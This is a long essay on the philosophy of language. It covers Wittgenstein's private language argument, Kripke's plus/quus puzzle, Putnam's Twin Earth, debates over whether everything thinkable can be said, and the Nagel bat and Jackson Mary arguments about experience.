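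Some of Wittgenstein's defenders replied that such a Crusoe could not have a language, because language is essentially social. This is hard to believe. Castañeda mentions the last speaker of Dalmatian, who presumably still spoke a language after the second-to-last speaker died and nobody was left to correct him. Unlike him, Crusoe did not learn his calls from others, but it would be surprising if that alone made his regular calls for gulls and snakes meaningless.

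Candlish and Wrisley give a better reply, which allows that Crusoe might have a language. The things around him are independent of his impressions of them, so he can mistake a gull for a tern in the mist and discover his error when the bird comes closer. A visitor could also watch him and learn his words, so they are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, objects that if Crusoe speaks a language, this must be because of facts about him and his world, not because somebody might come along and correct him. That seems right, but the birds are part of his world, so the reply can rely on them without mentioning the visitor.

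It then matters whether the diarist can also discover mistakes. Garrett describes a diarist who names several sensations and notices that S1, S2 and S3 always occur in that order. If he writes "S1" and the next sensation is plainly S3, he may conclude that the sensation he called "S1" was really S2. Simon Blackburn had raised this possibility, and Crispin Wright replied that a diarist would find too few such regularities for them to be of interest. Bain, in *Private Languages and Private Theorists* (2004), answers that Wright underestimated both how much data the diarist would have and how many theories he could try.

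These regularities give the diarist a difference between being right and seeming right, which he could not have on the second reading. They answer the third reading less well, because he can notice that a pattern has recurred only if it is already settled which sensations count as S1, and McGinn asked how he could settle that.

### Thomson's charge

In *Private Languages* (1964), Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked a version of the argument that Norman Malcolm had presented in a review of the *Investigations*. According to Coelho, she complained that it merely restates the verification principle, which holds that a sentence is meaningful only if there is some way to find out whether it is true. If "S" is meaningless because nobody can find out whether the diarist has used it correctly, the argument is no stronger than that principle, which had few defenders by then.

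Kenny remarked in a footnote that he, too, did not find in the *Investigations* the argument that Thomson attacked. Coelho develops the point by arguing that one can ask how to find out whether something is S only after someone has fixed what "S" applies to, and that Wittgenstein denies the diarist has done so. This answers Thomson's criticism as it bears on the third reading. Glock's principle is more vulnerable to that criticism because it does tie rules to the possibility of finding out.

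Garrett thinks that even this much verificationism would be fairly mild. There may well be truths about the external world that nobody can ever discover, but it is much stranger to suppose that words differ in meaning in ways that their speakers could never detect. Garrett still rejects the diary argument, because he thinks a diarist who looks for regularities can draw the distinction it requires.

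### Plus and quus

Wittgenstein's doubts about naming also apply to words unrelated to sensations. Earlier in the *Investigations*, a pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2. He does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, he replies that he went on in the same way as before. His earlier exercises only went up to 1000, so nothing he wrote in them shows that he misunderstood.

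Saul Kripke built a general problem on this case in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose Ann has never added a number as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should now say 5 to use the word as she did before. Kripke asks which fact about Ann makes this absurd suggestion false.

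Ann's past answers fit both functions. She may remember telling herself to count the two numbers out together, but the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". No feeling she has when she adds would determine what she should answer for 68 and 57. She is certainly disposed to say 125. But she is also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and has no disposition concerning numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so the correct answers can't simply be the ones she is disposed to give. Kripke concludes that even someone who could see everything in her mind would not find the fact that she means plus. Wright (1984) notes that this argument does not depend on the verification principle.

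On Kripke's solution, there is no such fact, but people are entitled to say that someone means plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough. They are not yet entitled to say this of a child who keeps answering 5. If we consider Ann on her own, there is nobody for her to agree with, and we can say only that her answers seem right to her. On this view, a private language is impossible because meaning depends on a community.

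The main objection is that the community faces the same problem as Ann. Its members have also added only finitely many numbers, so the sceptic can ask whether they all mean a version of quus that departs from addition at some enormous number. If nothing about one person rules this out, it is hard to see how anything about a million people could. Kripke did not claim that agreement makes 125 correct, but then nothing in his solution makes the community as a whole right or wrong. Yet Garrett points out that it should be possible for everyone to misuse a word together.

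It is also doubtful that Wittgenstein held this view. He states the paradox that any action can be made to fit any rule, and immediately adds that it rests on a misunderstanding. The sceptic treats whatever guides Ann as a sign that needs interpreting, and then offers a deviant interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that there is a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that people show it in what they call "following the rule" and "going against it". Ann, for instance, learned to add and now goes on as she was taught.

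Kripke and Wittgenstein agree, however, that no formula, picture or feeling determines what "plus" means merely by being in Ann's mind when she says it, because each could accompany more than one way of using the word.

### Twin Earth

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the link between meaning and inner states with a different argument in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but instead of H₂O it is a compound with a long formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. People there speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water".

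Putnam considers a man on Earth named Oscar and his exact double on Twin Earth, who has the same thoughts, sensations and habits. The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows the chemical makeup of what they call "water". When Oscar uses the word, he is talking about H₂O, which he and his neighbours drink and wash in, while his double is talking about XYZ. If somebody had brought a glass of XYZ to Earth and Oscar had called it water, he would have been wrong, although he could not have found out at the time. The two men's inner states match but their words refer to different things, so inner states alone do not determine reference.

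Human bodies are full of water, so the two men could not match molecule for molecule. This flaw in the example doesn't undermine the argument, since Putnam makes the same point with aluminium and molybdenum, two metals that a layman might not be able to tell apart. He also gives an example that doesn't involve a second planet. He says he can't tell an elm from a beech and knows only that each is a large deciduous tree. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, because he relies on other speakers who can tell the difference.

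These cases raise a problem for Locke's account of the child who calls part of a peacock's tail gold. On Locke's theory the child is right, in the child's own sense of the word, whereas on Putnam's the child is using the same word as the goldsmith and is mistaken about the peacock. The child's parents would surely also say that the child is mistaken.

One objection to Putnam is that in 1750 "water" applied to any liquid that looked and behaved in a certain way. If so, both men meant the same thing by it. This kind of account is plausible for some words, such as "medicine", which covers anything that cures, whatever its chemistry. It is less plausible for "water" and "gold", because people defer to experts about which samples are genuine.

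### Sharing a word without sharing an experience

Twin Earth shows that matching inner states are not enough for two speakers to mean the same thing by a word. The beetle in the box suggests that they are not necessary either, since people can share a word even if their boxes hold different things. Locke imagines two men, one of whom sees violets the way the other sees marigolds, and vice versa. Both could mean the same thing by "blue", since each accepts correction from the other and counts as wrong if he calls a marigold blue.

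This conclusion requires much less than the claim that a private language is impossible. Even if Law and Ayer are right that the diarist's "S" has a meaning, English speakers still use "blue" by public standards and can share its meaning without comparing experiences. But they could not rule out that each of them also has a private meaning for the word. Wittgenstein asks whether "red" might mean something known to everyone and also something known only to the individual speaker. He thinks the private meaning would serve no purpose. If his diary argument fails, it might serve one for the speaker, though not in conversation.

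It does not follow that speakers can express all their inner states. If the diary argument succeeds, no language, not even one of Ann's own, could have a word for something that only she could know. Any such thing would therefore be strongly inexpressible. To avoid this result, one must also assume that if there can't be a language about things of some sort, there are no things of that sort. Castañeda states this assumption explicitly, and notes that some philosophers would reject it and say that what is given in experience is "simply ineffable".

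Garrett thinks Wittgenstein has a better argument, which supports something like this assumption for sensations. Garrett takes it from John Cook, who objected to the idea that two people can never literally have the same headache. If a man has his father's build, nobody would say that the two builds are merely similar because one belongs to the father. Builds that are exactly alike are the same build, and Cook thinks the same is true of headaches. If Cook is right, a headache is not an object that only one person can have, so a private word would have nothing to name.

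Cook's argument removes one reason for thinking that a sensation cannot be put into words. But it does not supply words for the sensation or show that another person could find out what someone's headache is like. Two people might have the same headache, in Cook's sense, while neither can describe it or knows that the other has it.

The philosopher L. C. Holborow suggested a compromise. In a *partially* private language, a speaker uses public words for the general kind of sensation, such as a headache, and a private sign for a distinctive quality that the speaker can recognise but cannot convey. Coelho's reply depends on what "cannot" means. If the quality merely has no name yet, the speaker can relate it to sensations that do, and other people can begin to understand the new sign, so the quality is at most weakly inexpressible. If no public description is possible even in principle, the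 private sign faces the same objection as the diarist's "S".

### What drops out with the beetle

Is the thing in the box irrelevant only to what "beetle" means, or also to why people behave as they do? C. W. K. Mundle called Wittgenstein a "linguistic behaviourist", meaning someone who holds that we cannot talk about inner experiences even if there are any. Some of Wittgenstein's remarks can be read as making an even stronger claim. He says that if private sensations differed without affecting how anyone used the word "pain", the difference would be like a wheel that turns without moving anything else, and so is not part of the mechanism. A psychologist might conclude that we don't need to study private sensations at all.

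Holborow answered that Wittgenstein excludes only experiences that have no natural expression. Coelho doubts that Wittgenstein ever drew this distinction, but agrees that he was no behaviourist. Wittgenstein himself raises the charge of behaviourism and rejects it. He says there could hardly be a greater difference than that between pain behaviour with pain and pain behaviour without it. He calls a sensation "not a *something*, but not a *nothing* either", and says he rejects only the picture of sensation words as labels for private objects.

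The beetle example does not support the stronger reading, because Wittgenstein stipulates that the villagers use the word in the same way whatever is in their boxes. Real sensations affect what people do. If a man's toothache turned into a tickle, he would cancel his dentist appointment. The word "toothache" can have public standards of use, and the man's pain can still have caused him to make the appointment.

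A swap of experiences that changed nobody's behaviour is a better case for the behaviourist. If tomatoes look to Ben as leaves look to Ann, and the two always sort and describe things alike, an account of their behaviour doesn't have to mention the difference between their experiences. But Ben's experience still makes him reach for the ripe tomato, just as Ann's makes her reach for it. Only the difference between the two experiences has no effect on behaviour. A psychologist who wanted to know how tomatoes look to Ben, and not just what he will do with them, could not ignore that difference.

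## Whether everything thinkable can be said

If Wittgenstein is right about the diarist, no language could have a word for something that only one person could know. Many philosophers have thought that no such thing exists, because people can in principle say whatever they can think. The logician Alfred Tarski, the philosophers John Searle and Donald Davidson, and the philosopher and linguist Jerrold Katz each defended such a claim. Their claims are easy to confuse but differ in what they cover.

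| | What people can express | In which language |
|---|---|---|
| **Tarski** (1930s) | Anything that anyone can speak about meaningfully | Any everyday language, if necessary after its speakers have extended it |
| **Searle** (1969) | Whatever a speaker means | Some possible language, such as an extended version of the speaker's own |
| **Katz** (1972) | Every proposition, including those nobody has yet thought of | Every natural language |
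| **Davidson** (1974) | At least a good part of what the speakers of any other language say | Our own |

A thought that nobody has tried to communicate could be a counterexample to Katz's claim but not to Davidson's, which is only about languages.

### Tarski and Katz on what languages can express

Tarski made his claim in an argument about paradoxes. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, quotes him as contrasting everyday languages with the artificial languages of logic. Logicians fix the vocabulary of an artificial language in advance, but an everyday language is "not something finished, closed, or bounded by clear limits". If another language has a word that English lacks, English speakers can add one. Tarski thought that this openness also leads to paradoxes. If people can talk about anything in a language, they can talk about its own sentences, including "This sentence is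 false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true.

Tarski gave no evidence from actual languages, but the linguist Roman Jakobson later supplied some. When speakers of Chukchi, a language of north-eastern Siberia, began to write about chalk and steel, they called them "writing soap" and "hard iron". Jakobson also described a Samoyed language that has the same word for "and" and "or", and its speakers add "both" or "one of them" when the difference matters. In all these cases people already knew what they wanted to say, and the examples do not show that they could find or invent words for every thought.

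Katz claimed that everything thinkable can be said. He held that every natural language has a sentence for every proposition, where a proposition is both what a sentence means and a possible thought. As evidence, he observed that speakers almost always find a sentence for what they are thinking, and that when they fail, they blame themselves rather than their language. The linguist Edward Keenan replied that everyone has struggled to express a thought, and asked how Katz could know that the language was never at fault.

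Katz also argued that we would expect human language to fit human thought, since both come from the same biology. He believed that all languages draw on the same basic meanings, and that people can combine these to form any proposition. But he admitted that he could only sketch why the basic meanings would be enough. His definition of a proposition as whatever a sentence means can make this gap easy to miss, because it guarantees that every proposition has a sentence. It doesn't show that sentences can express every thought people can have, which needs a separate argument.

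Katz's claim implies that every language can express whatever any other can, and linguists have looked for exceptions. In 2011 Amy Rose Deal reported that Nez Perce, a language of the north-western United States, has no way to express "must", though Deal later accepted a version of the view that all languages can express the same things. Enos concludes that the question is badly posed, because there is no precise way to tell what belongs to a language and what does not. Even perfect translation between all languages would not prove Katz right, since they might all lack a sentence for the same thought.

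### Searle's principle of expressibility

Searle summed up his principle as "whatever can be meant can be said". More exactly, if a speaker S means something, X, then there could be an expression E that expresses X exactly:

∀S ∀X (S means X → ◇∃E (E is an exact expression of X))

The diamond stands for "it is possible that", so a mere gap in someone's vocabulary is not a counterexample. Fraissler (2021), in *Thought, Language, and Reasoning*, notes two qualifications Searle added. An exact expression may not have the effect the speaker wants, such as moving hearers to tears, and it may be one that nobody else can understand. Searle therefore claims that language can code whatever a speaker means, but not that speakers can always convey or reproduce it.

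Searle needed the principle for his theory of speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising and warning. "I will come to your party tomorrow" may be a promise to a friend or a parent's warning to a teenage son. If anyone who makes a promise could have said "I promise", a theorist can study promises by studying sentences that contain those words. Fraissler argues that Searle therefore meant "explicit" by "exact".

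On this reading, the principle is plausible but does not show much about inexpressible experiences. In one of Searle's examples, a person who is asked "Are you going to the movies?" answers "Yes" but could have said "Yes, I am going to the movies". People often leave out words they could easily have included, but this gives us no reason to think that a speaker trying to describe a red door over the telephone has words for its exact shade.

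Navarro-Reyes (2009), in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, reconstructs a more ambitious argument that Searle's principle is true by definition. To give a counterexample, someone has to indicate which content nobody can express, and in doing so they seem to express it. But a speaker can indicate something without expressing it, for example by using the phrase "the shade I saw at noon". People can also have good reason to believe that inexpressible truths exist without being able to give an example, just as they can have good reason to believe that a house has mice without anyone having seen them.

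Fraissler defends the stronger principle that people can express whatever they can think in a way that others could in principle understand. He derives it by combining Searle's principle with Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. He needs both because Wittgenstein's argument alone does not show that there are words for every thought.

### What speakers leave unstated

A later argument by Searle himself casts doubt on the principle. He argued that words have definite conditions of success only against a *Background* of practical abilities and habits. "Cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but someone who mowed a cake would not have done what the speaker asked. In another example, a customer orders a hamburger and the waiter brings one encased in a block of concrete. The customer could rule this out by adding "not in concrete", but the waiter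 could still bring a hamburger that weighs 580 kilograms.

François Recanati, another philosopher of language, distinguishes local from global expressibility. For each Background assumption there is a sentence that states it, but no sentence states them all. Navarro-Reyes adds that the Background consists largely of knowing how to do things, rather than being a list of assumptions. For example, nobody can learn to swim just by reading a book.

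Navarro-Reyes concludes that a sentence always means either more or less than its speaker does. In a restaurant for space travellers that seals all its food in concrete to preserve it for the journey, a concrete-covered hamburger would be what the customer had ordered, and "hamburger" would still have its usual meaning. A speaker cannot foresee everything that other speakers would accept as literally fulfilling the order. Navarro-Reyes still keeps Searle's principle, because he thinks theories of mind and language need it. He adds a second principle, that any expression a speaker takes to be exact may turn out to mean something else.

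The Background undermines the idea that a sentence can be exact by itself, but it does not give an example of an inexpressible thought. A person who orders a hamburger is not usually thinking about concrete, and if it occurs to them, they can mention it. Their wish for a hamburger depends on the Background as much as their words do. The sentence can therefore match the wish, since neither settles what to do about concrete.

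### Whether giving something a name is enough

Suppose Ann calls the exact way the red door looks to her "glim". Wittgenstein would deny that the word has a meaning. If he is wrong, her language now has a word for the experience, and it seems people can make any experience expressible by naming it. Expressibility would then be trivial, and Ben would still not know how the door looks to Ann.

People could also name truths. Kukla pointed out that "her insight is true" does not state a woman's insight that snow is white, because the same words would have fitted any other insight she might have had. This reply fails for proper names. Suppose that an alien knows a truth that no human can grasp, and tells us that this truth is named "Zed". The name always stands for that particular truth, so "Zed is true" can be true only if what the alien knows is the case. We could then code a truth that we could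 not understand at all.

Hofweber suspects that this trick shows everything to be expressible only in a shallow sense. He allows people names for any ordinary object, however remote, but not for truths or facts. He also proposes that a truth is beyond humans in the relevant sense if a creature that knew it, and had also mastered our language, could not communicate it to us however hard it tried. The alien's truth is beyond us by this test, because we have learned only its name.

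A person can easily encode an experience by naming it, but the name does little to convey the experience to anyone else. Someone who complains that an experience is inexpressible is rarely asking for a new word that nobody else would understand.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson examines the idea that different peoples, or different ages, divide up the world so differently that one group could not even state what another believes. He associates each of these "conceptual schemes" with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another, so a completely foreign scheme would belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours. He argues that we cannot make sense of such a language.

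One quick argument that we could interpret any language is that any evidence that some noises are speech would also be evidence that we could interpret them. Davidson believed the conclusion, but *Ineffability and Religion*, an essay by the philosopher A. W. Moore, quotes him as finding this argument too short. The argument comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language.

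Davidson's longer argument turns on truth. Speakers of the foreign language would presumably say many true things, so we would have to understand what it is for a sentence to be true but untranslatable. Tarski had required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for each of its sentences, a statement like this one:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence. Davidson thought this requirement captures how we use the concept of truth, and he concluded that we do not understand truth in a language independently of translation. If he is right, it makes no sense to call a sentence true but untranslatable.

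He also considered languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails past, and a companion says "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with its second mast in a different place. The companion may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" to mean ketch. To decide between these explanations, we have to assume that the companion is right about most other things and uses most other words as we do. The result, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, is that nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own.

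The argument about truth is not convincing as it stands. An English speaker who wants to state in English when a German sentence is true needs a translation, but speakers of an untranslatable language could write a theory of truth for it in that language. *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of course notes, observes that such a theory does not analyse the concept of truth, so it is hard to see how it could show that truth requires translatability into English. Translation is also not the only possible evidence of speech. If aliens exchanged long series of sounds and then built a bridge together, each doing a different part of the work, we would have good reason to think they had been talking.

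Even if Davidson is right about languages, a person might have a thought that no language can express. He had separate reasons for doubting that there could be thought without language. In the 1974 essay he also rejects the idea that every language distorts reality and that only a wordless mind can grasp things as they are. He argues that such a mind would have no concepts.

### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people with a permanent mental age of nine can speak and reason about many things but will never understand general relativity. Nagel imagined a species whose members are all like this. We could translate what they say, so Davidson would agree that they have a language.

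Suppose the members of some species can never understand certain truths that we can, such as that space is curved. These truths would hold even if humans had never existed, because the curvature of space does not depend on our ability to describe it. A member of the species might argue, like Davidson, that they have no notion of truth beyond what they can express in their own language, and conclude that there are no truths they could never understand. That conclusion would be false, because it infers what the world is like from the limits of one species. Nagel thinks we would make the same mistake if we drew that conclusion about ourselves.

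Nagel's example gives a strong reason to reject the step from "we could never express it" to "there is no such truth". It does not refute Davidson's claim about wholly untranslatable languages, because we can translate everything these people say, even though they cannot translate everything we say. It also does not show that humans have a similar limit. Our abilities, together with writing and mathematics, might be enough to express everything, though it would be surprising if they were.

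Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that it is incoherent to claim that some truths have a logical structure humans cannot represent. On Filcheva's view, whatever humans cannot express is not a truth. It may instead be something people could grasp only through a kind of insight without concepts, such as why anything exists.

### Moore's low standard

Relativity is inexpressible for the people in Nagel's example but not for us, so it matters whose languages count. Moore proposes a very inclusive standard in *Ineffability and Religion*, by which something is expressible if and only if it has a content that is true or false and that follows from the content of some possible representation in some possible language that a finite being could in principle understand. Presumably the representation has to be consistent, since in standard logic everything follows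 from a contradiction.

Moore argues that every truth meets this standard. He first claims that every truth has a possible representation, though not necessarily a linguistic one. A cockroach finding its way back to some scrambled eggs, for example, represents where they are. If two representations are true, the combination of what they represent is also true, so it must have a possible representation too. Suppose one is the cockroach's and the other is a person's belief about human endurance. No cockroach could represent both, and any representation of both would have to be abstract enough to count as linguistic. The same argument applies to any truth, because the cockroach's representation was chosen arbitrarily.

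Moore's argument is weak where it assumes that a single representation could always combine the two. Someone who believes in inexpressible truths can say that some of them are available only from a particular point of view, and that no thinker could occupy that point of view and also stand back from it. Moore needs an argument that a more abstract description would always preserve the content.

Moore does accept that some *knowledge* is inexpressible, such as knowing what it is for something to be green. This knowledge lets a person know that a particular leaf is green, but Moore denies that it has a content of its own that could be true or false. If he is right, a person who cannot put it into words is not leaving any truth unstated.

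### More properties than sentences

A simple counting argument seems to prove Katz and Searle wrong. Hofweber (2018), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, a chapter first published in 2006, discusses whether there are properties that no English sentence can ascribe to anything. The counting argument starts from the fact that English has finitely many basic words and every sentence is finitely long, so one could put all English sentences in a numbered list, starting with the shortest and ordering those of the same length alphabetically. Mathematicians call a set *countable* if such a list can include all its members.

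The real numbers, which include every infinite decimal, are not countable. Given any list of decimals between 0 and 1, one can construct a decimal that is not on it. Its first digit is 6 if the first number on the list has 5 as its first digit, and 5 otherwise. Its second digit depends in the same way on the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new number therefore differs from every number on the list in at least one digit.

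Each positive real number *r* gives a different property, such as being more than *r* metres long, so there are more properties than sentences. If each sentence can ascribe only one property, most properties have no sentence that ascribes them.

Hofweber rejects the last step because one sentence can express different things on different occasions. "It is longer than that" ascribes a different property depending on which length "that" refers to. A single English sentence can therefore be used to ascribe uncountably many properties.

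This matters for Hofweber's view of what properties are. He wants to explain the sentence "Clinton and Reagan share a property that Nixon lacks" without supposing that the world contains properties as well as people. He treats it as short for an endless list of alternatives, that Clinton and Reagan like sushi and Nixon does not, or that they are tall and he is not, and so on. If some properties have no words, the list seems to leave them out. Hofweber therefore lets the alternatives mention any object *x*, so that the whole has this form:

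There is an *x* such that φ₁(*x*) or φ₂(*x*) or φ₃(*x*) or …

One of the alternatives might be that Clinton and Reagan are taller than *x* and Nixon is not. (In full, the formula may need infinitely many variables like *x*.)

The reply works only if speakers can refer to any object they like, including numbers with infinitely many digits that follow no rule. Pointing gives some reason to think they can. If lengths vary continuously, a speaker who points at a stick and says "that length" can refer to any of uncountably many lengths, depending on the stick. The listener can see roughly how long the stick is, but neither of them will ever know all the digits of its length. Context therefore greatly expands what speakers can refer to, but adds much less to what they can convey.

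### Truths that no human could represent

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Hofweber asks whether there are truths that humans could represent neither in language nor in thought. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Perhaps other creatures could represent truths that we cannot. They could tell us the names of objects we had missed, but we might also lack a way of combining thoughts, as a creature without anything like "because" would. That creature could not come to understand "The road is wet because it rained" by learning more names, since the sentence connects two claims rather than just ascribing a property to an object.

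If there are many truths like this, it is puzzling that people never seem to come across them. Hofweber compares the situation to arithmetic. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, so someone who knew only these operations would never come across one half, although there are infinitely many fractions between any two whole numbers. Similarly, the cause or explanation of something we can describe may always be something else we can describe, even if there are many truths we cannot.

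Hofweber thinks that people who regard facts as part of the world, whether or not anyone describes them, should expect some to be inexpressible. But he leans towards a different view, on which talk about "every fact" only generalises over the sentences of one's own language. "Every fact is expressible" then amounts to "it is expressible that snow is white, and it is expressible that grass is green", and so on through all the facts that English speakers can state, so it is bound to be true. Hofweber accepts the consequence that no alien could represent a fact that humans cannot.

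Nagel's example shows what is wrong with relying on this argument. When the people in it say "every fact is expressible" in their own language, they generalise over *their* sentences, so by the same reasoning what they say is true. Yet we can state facts about relativity that they cannot. So the truth of that sentence, in their language or ours, does not show that nobody can represent more than its speakers can. Hofweber can answer that if we try to say what the aliens know and we do not, we will find no fact to mention, but the people in the example would find none either.

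### Counting brain states

Each thought or experience that humans actually have can get its own label only if there are enough texts to label them all. Suppose that a language has 50,000 words and that a label can be any string of them, grammatical or not. This gives 50,000ⁿ labels of *n* words. Two words are enough to label 2.5 billion different states, so if a person could see ten million shades, each could have a two-word name. Information theorists measure a choice among N equally likely options as log₂ N bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. If all 50,000 words are equally likely, each carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. In ordinary prose a word carries less, because readers can often guess what comes next.

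A complete description of a brain would need a far longer label. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each is either firing or not firing at a given moment, specifying which are firing takes 86 billion bits, or about 5.5 billion words. A speaker who produced 150 words a minute without a break would need 70 years to say them. Real neurons vary in more ways than this, and a finer description would take longer still. But if the number of possible states is finite, each can have its own label, and the obstacle is the time needed to say it, as with the distances between grains of sand.

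The conclusion changes if brain states can vary continuously. If a neuron's voltage can have any value within a range, there are uncountably many possible states but only countably many finite texts, so most exact states have no label. A speaker could still refer to one of them as "the state I am in now", but could not describe it exactly.

But such precise differences probably carry no content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts and that random noise blurs differences smaller than a tenth of a millivolt. The rest of the brain can then reliably distinguish about 1,000 levels, which takes only about 10 bits, less than a single word carries. If two voltages differ by a billionth of a millivolt, nothing the person thinks, remembers or does could reliably depend on which of them occurred, so it is hard to see how one could represent something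 about the world that the other does not. If the exact voltage still affected what an experience is like, experiences would differ in ways that the person having them could never notice.

There is probably no shortage of labels, but a label, like the number on the paint maker's chart, expresses nothing to a hearer who cannot look it up. Suppose "violin Tuesday gravel" labels Ann's state when she looks at the red door, and Ben has a codebook. If the codebook defines the label as "seeing something the colour of a ripe tomato, only browner", he understands her because of that description, which Ann could have used instead. If it lists the neurons that are firing, Ben can identify her brain state exactly, but he still will not know that she is looking at something red unless he also knows how such patterns are related to experience.

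## What only experience seems to teach

Suppose Ben does know how patterns of firing neurons are related to experience, along with every other scientific fact about people. He can work out from a scan of Ann's brain that she is looking at something red. Some philosophers argue that if Ben had never seen red, he still would not know what seeing it is like for her, however many true sentences he had learned.

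### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, chose an animal whose senses are very unlike ours. Most bats perceive an object's distance, size, shape and texture by making high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes. Nagel assumes that bats have experiences, so there is something it is like to perceive a moth by echo. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic, but that is what it would be like for a *person* to behave like a bat, and Nagel wants to know what it is like for the bat.

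People can say a little about what it is like to be a bat. Nagel describes bat sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and thinks that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. But he believes that each of these general kinds of experience also has a specific character that humans cannot conceive. He concludes that there are facts that no human language can express. To anyone who finds this absurd, he suggests imagining Martians who study humans and cannot conceive what human experience is like. They would be wrong to decide that it has no definite character.

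Even if Nagel is right, bat experience may not be strongly inexpressible, because bats that could talk might have words for it. He holds that facts about experience depend on a point of view, but that a point of view is a type that many individuals can share. One person can know and say what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. Wittgenstein's argument against a private language does not rule out a language for sonar experience, because any number of bats could speak it.

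Nagel also thinks human languages could describe experience better than they do now. He proposes an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences, at least in part, to beings who cannot have them. One could begin by trying to explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see, though he expects any such explanation to reach a "blank wall" eventually. He thinks comparisons such as "Red is like the sound of a trumpet" are of little use, but that the structure of perception might be easier to describe. What blind people know about the similarities among colours suggests that he is right about structure.

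### Fred and Mary

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar argument about human beings. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagines a man called Fred who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone blindfolds him and mixes up the tomatoes, he makes the same two groups again once the blindfold is off. Fred says he sees two colours where everyone else sees one, and that they are as different as yellow and blue. He calls them "red₁" and "red₂", but has never managed to teach his friends the difference. Scientists find that his eyes separate two groups of wavelengths that other people's eyes do not. They can learn everything physical about Fred and still not know what the extra colour looks like.

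Fred's friends could build an instrument that measures the wavelengths and then use his two words correctly. "This tomato is red₁" would express a fact about the tomato for them as well as for him. But they would have no idea how the tomato looks to Fred.

Jackson's better-known example involves ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or say that the sky is blue. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thinks it is obvious that she learns what it is like to see red.

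His target was physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument like this:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. She does not know everything about them, because she learns something more about them when she leaves the room.
3. Therefore, there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

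Jackson's argument is about what Mary learns about other people. When she first sees a red tomato, he argues, she realises that their experiences had a feature all along that she had missed. She also learns something about herself, but that is unsurprising, because until then she had no experience of red to know about.

### Mary as an argument about language

The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that the argument proves too much. Suppose someone who believes that experiences have non-physical qualities lectures Mary about them on her black-and-white television. She would still learn something on her release, so the argument seems to work equally well against the lecturer's theory. Jackson answers that lectures can tell Mary everything physical but cannot tell her everything about these qualities. That may save his argument against physicalism, but it also suggests that Mary's difficulty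 has little to do with physics. Sentences about non-physical qualities help her no more than sentences about neurons do. The argument can therefore take a form that does not mention physics:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything that sentences could teach her about seeing red.
2. On her release, she learns something about seeing red.
3. Therefore, she learns something that sentences could not have taught her.

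This conclusion is about what words can convey to someone who has never seen red, so it leaves open whether language can express what Mary learns. To show that she has discovered strongly inexpressible content, one would also have to show that what she learns is something true or false, and that no sentence expresses it, including any she might say after her release.

### A new fact

In these papers, Jackson holds that Mary learns a new fact. She would probably say so herself, but he admits that he cannot prove it.

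Another of Jackson's views makes it hard to understand how Mary could talk about her discovery. In 1982 he argued that qualia, the qualities of experience, may have no effect on the physical world. When one actor's fist moves across a cinema screen and another actor's head jerks back, the first image seems to cause the second, but the projector and film cause both. Jackson suggests that events in the brain could similarly cause both the hurtfulness of a pain and the words "It hurts". If the same is true of seeing red, the quality Mary discovers plays no part in making her exclaim over it. She would have said the same thing without it, so it is unclear how her words could be about that quality.

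Jackson later became a physicalist (*Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, The Philosophers' Magazine). By then, other philosophers had argued that Mary could learn something without learning a new fact.

### New abilities

The American philosopher David Lewis proposed that Mary acquires abilities. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he argues that knowing what an experience is like is being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. He compares people to a machine that stores information and also recognises patterns, using templates it made when it first encountered them. If the machine has a complete description of a pattern it has never encountered, it lacks no information about the pattern but may still be unable to recognise it, because nothing guarantees that it can make templates from descriptions.

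If Lewis is right, Mary's textbooks could not teach her what red looks like for much the same reason that a book cannot teach anyone to swim. Learning to swim means gaining an ability rather than discovering a truth that sentences cannot express, and on his view the same is true of learning what red looks like.

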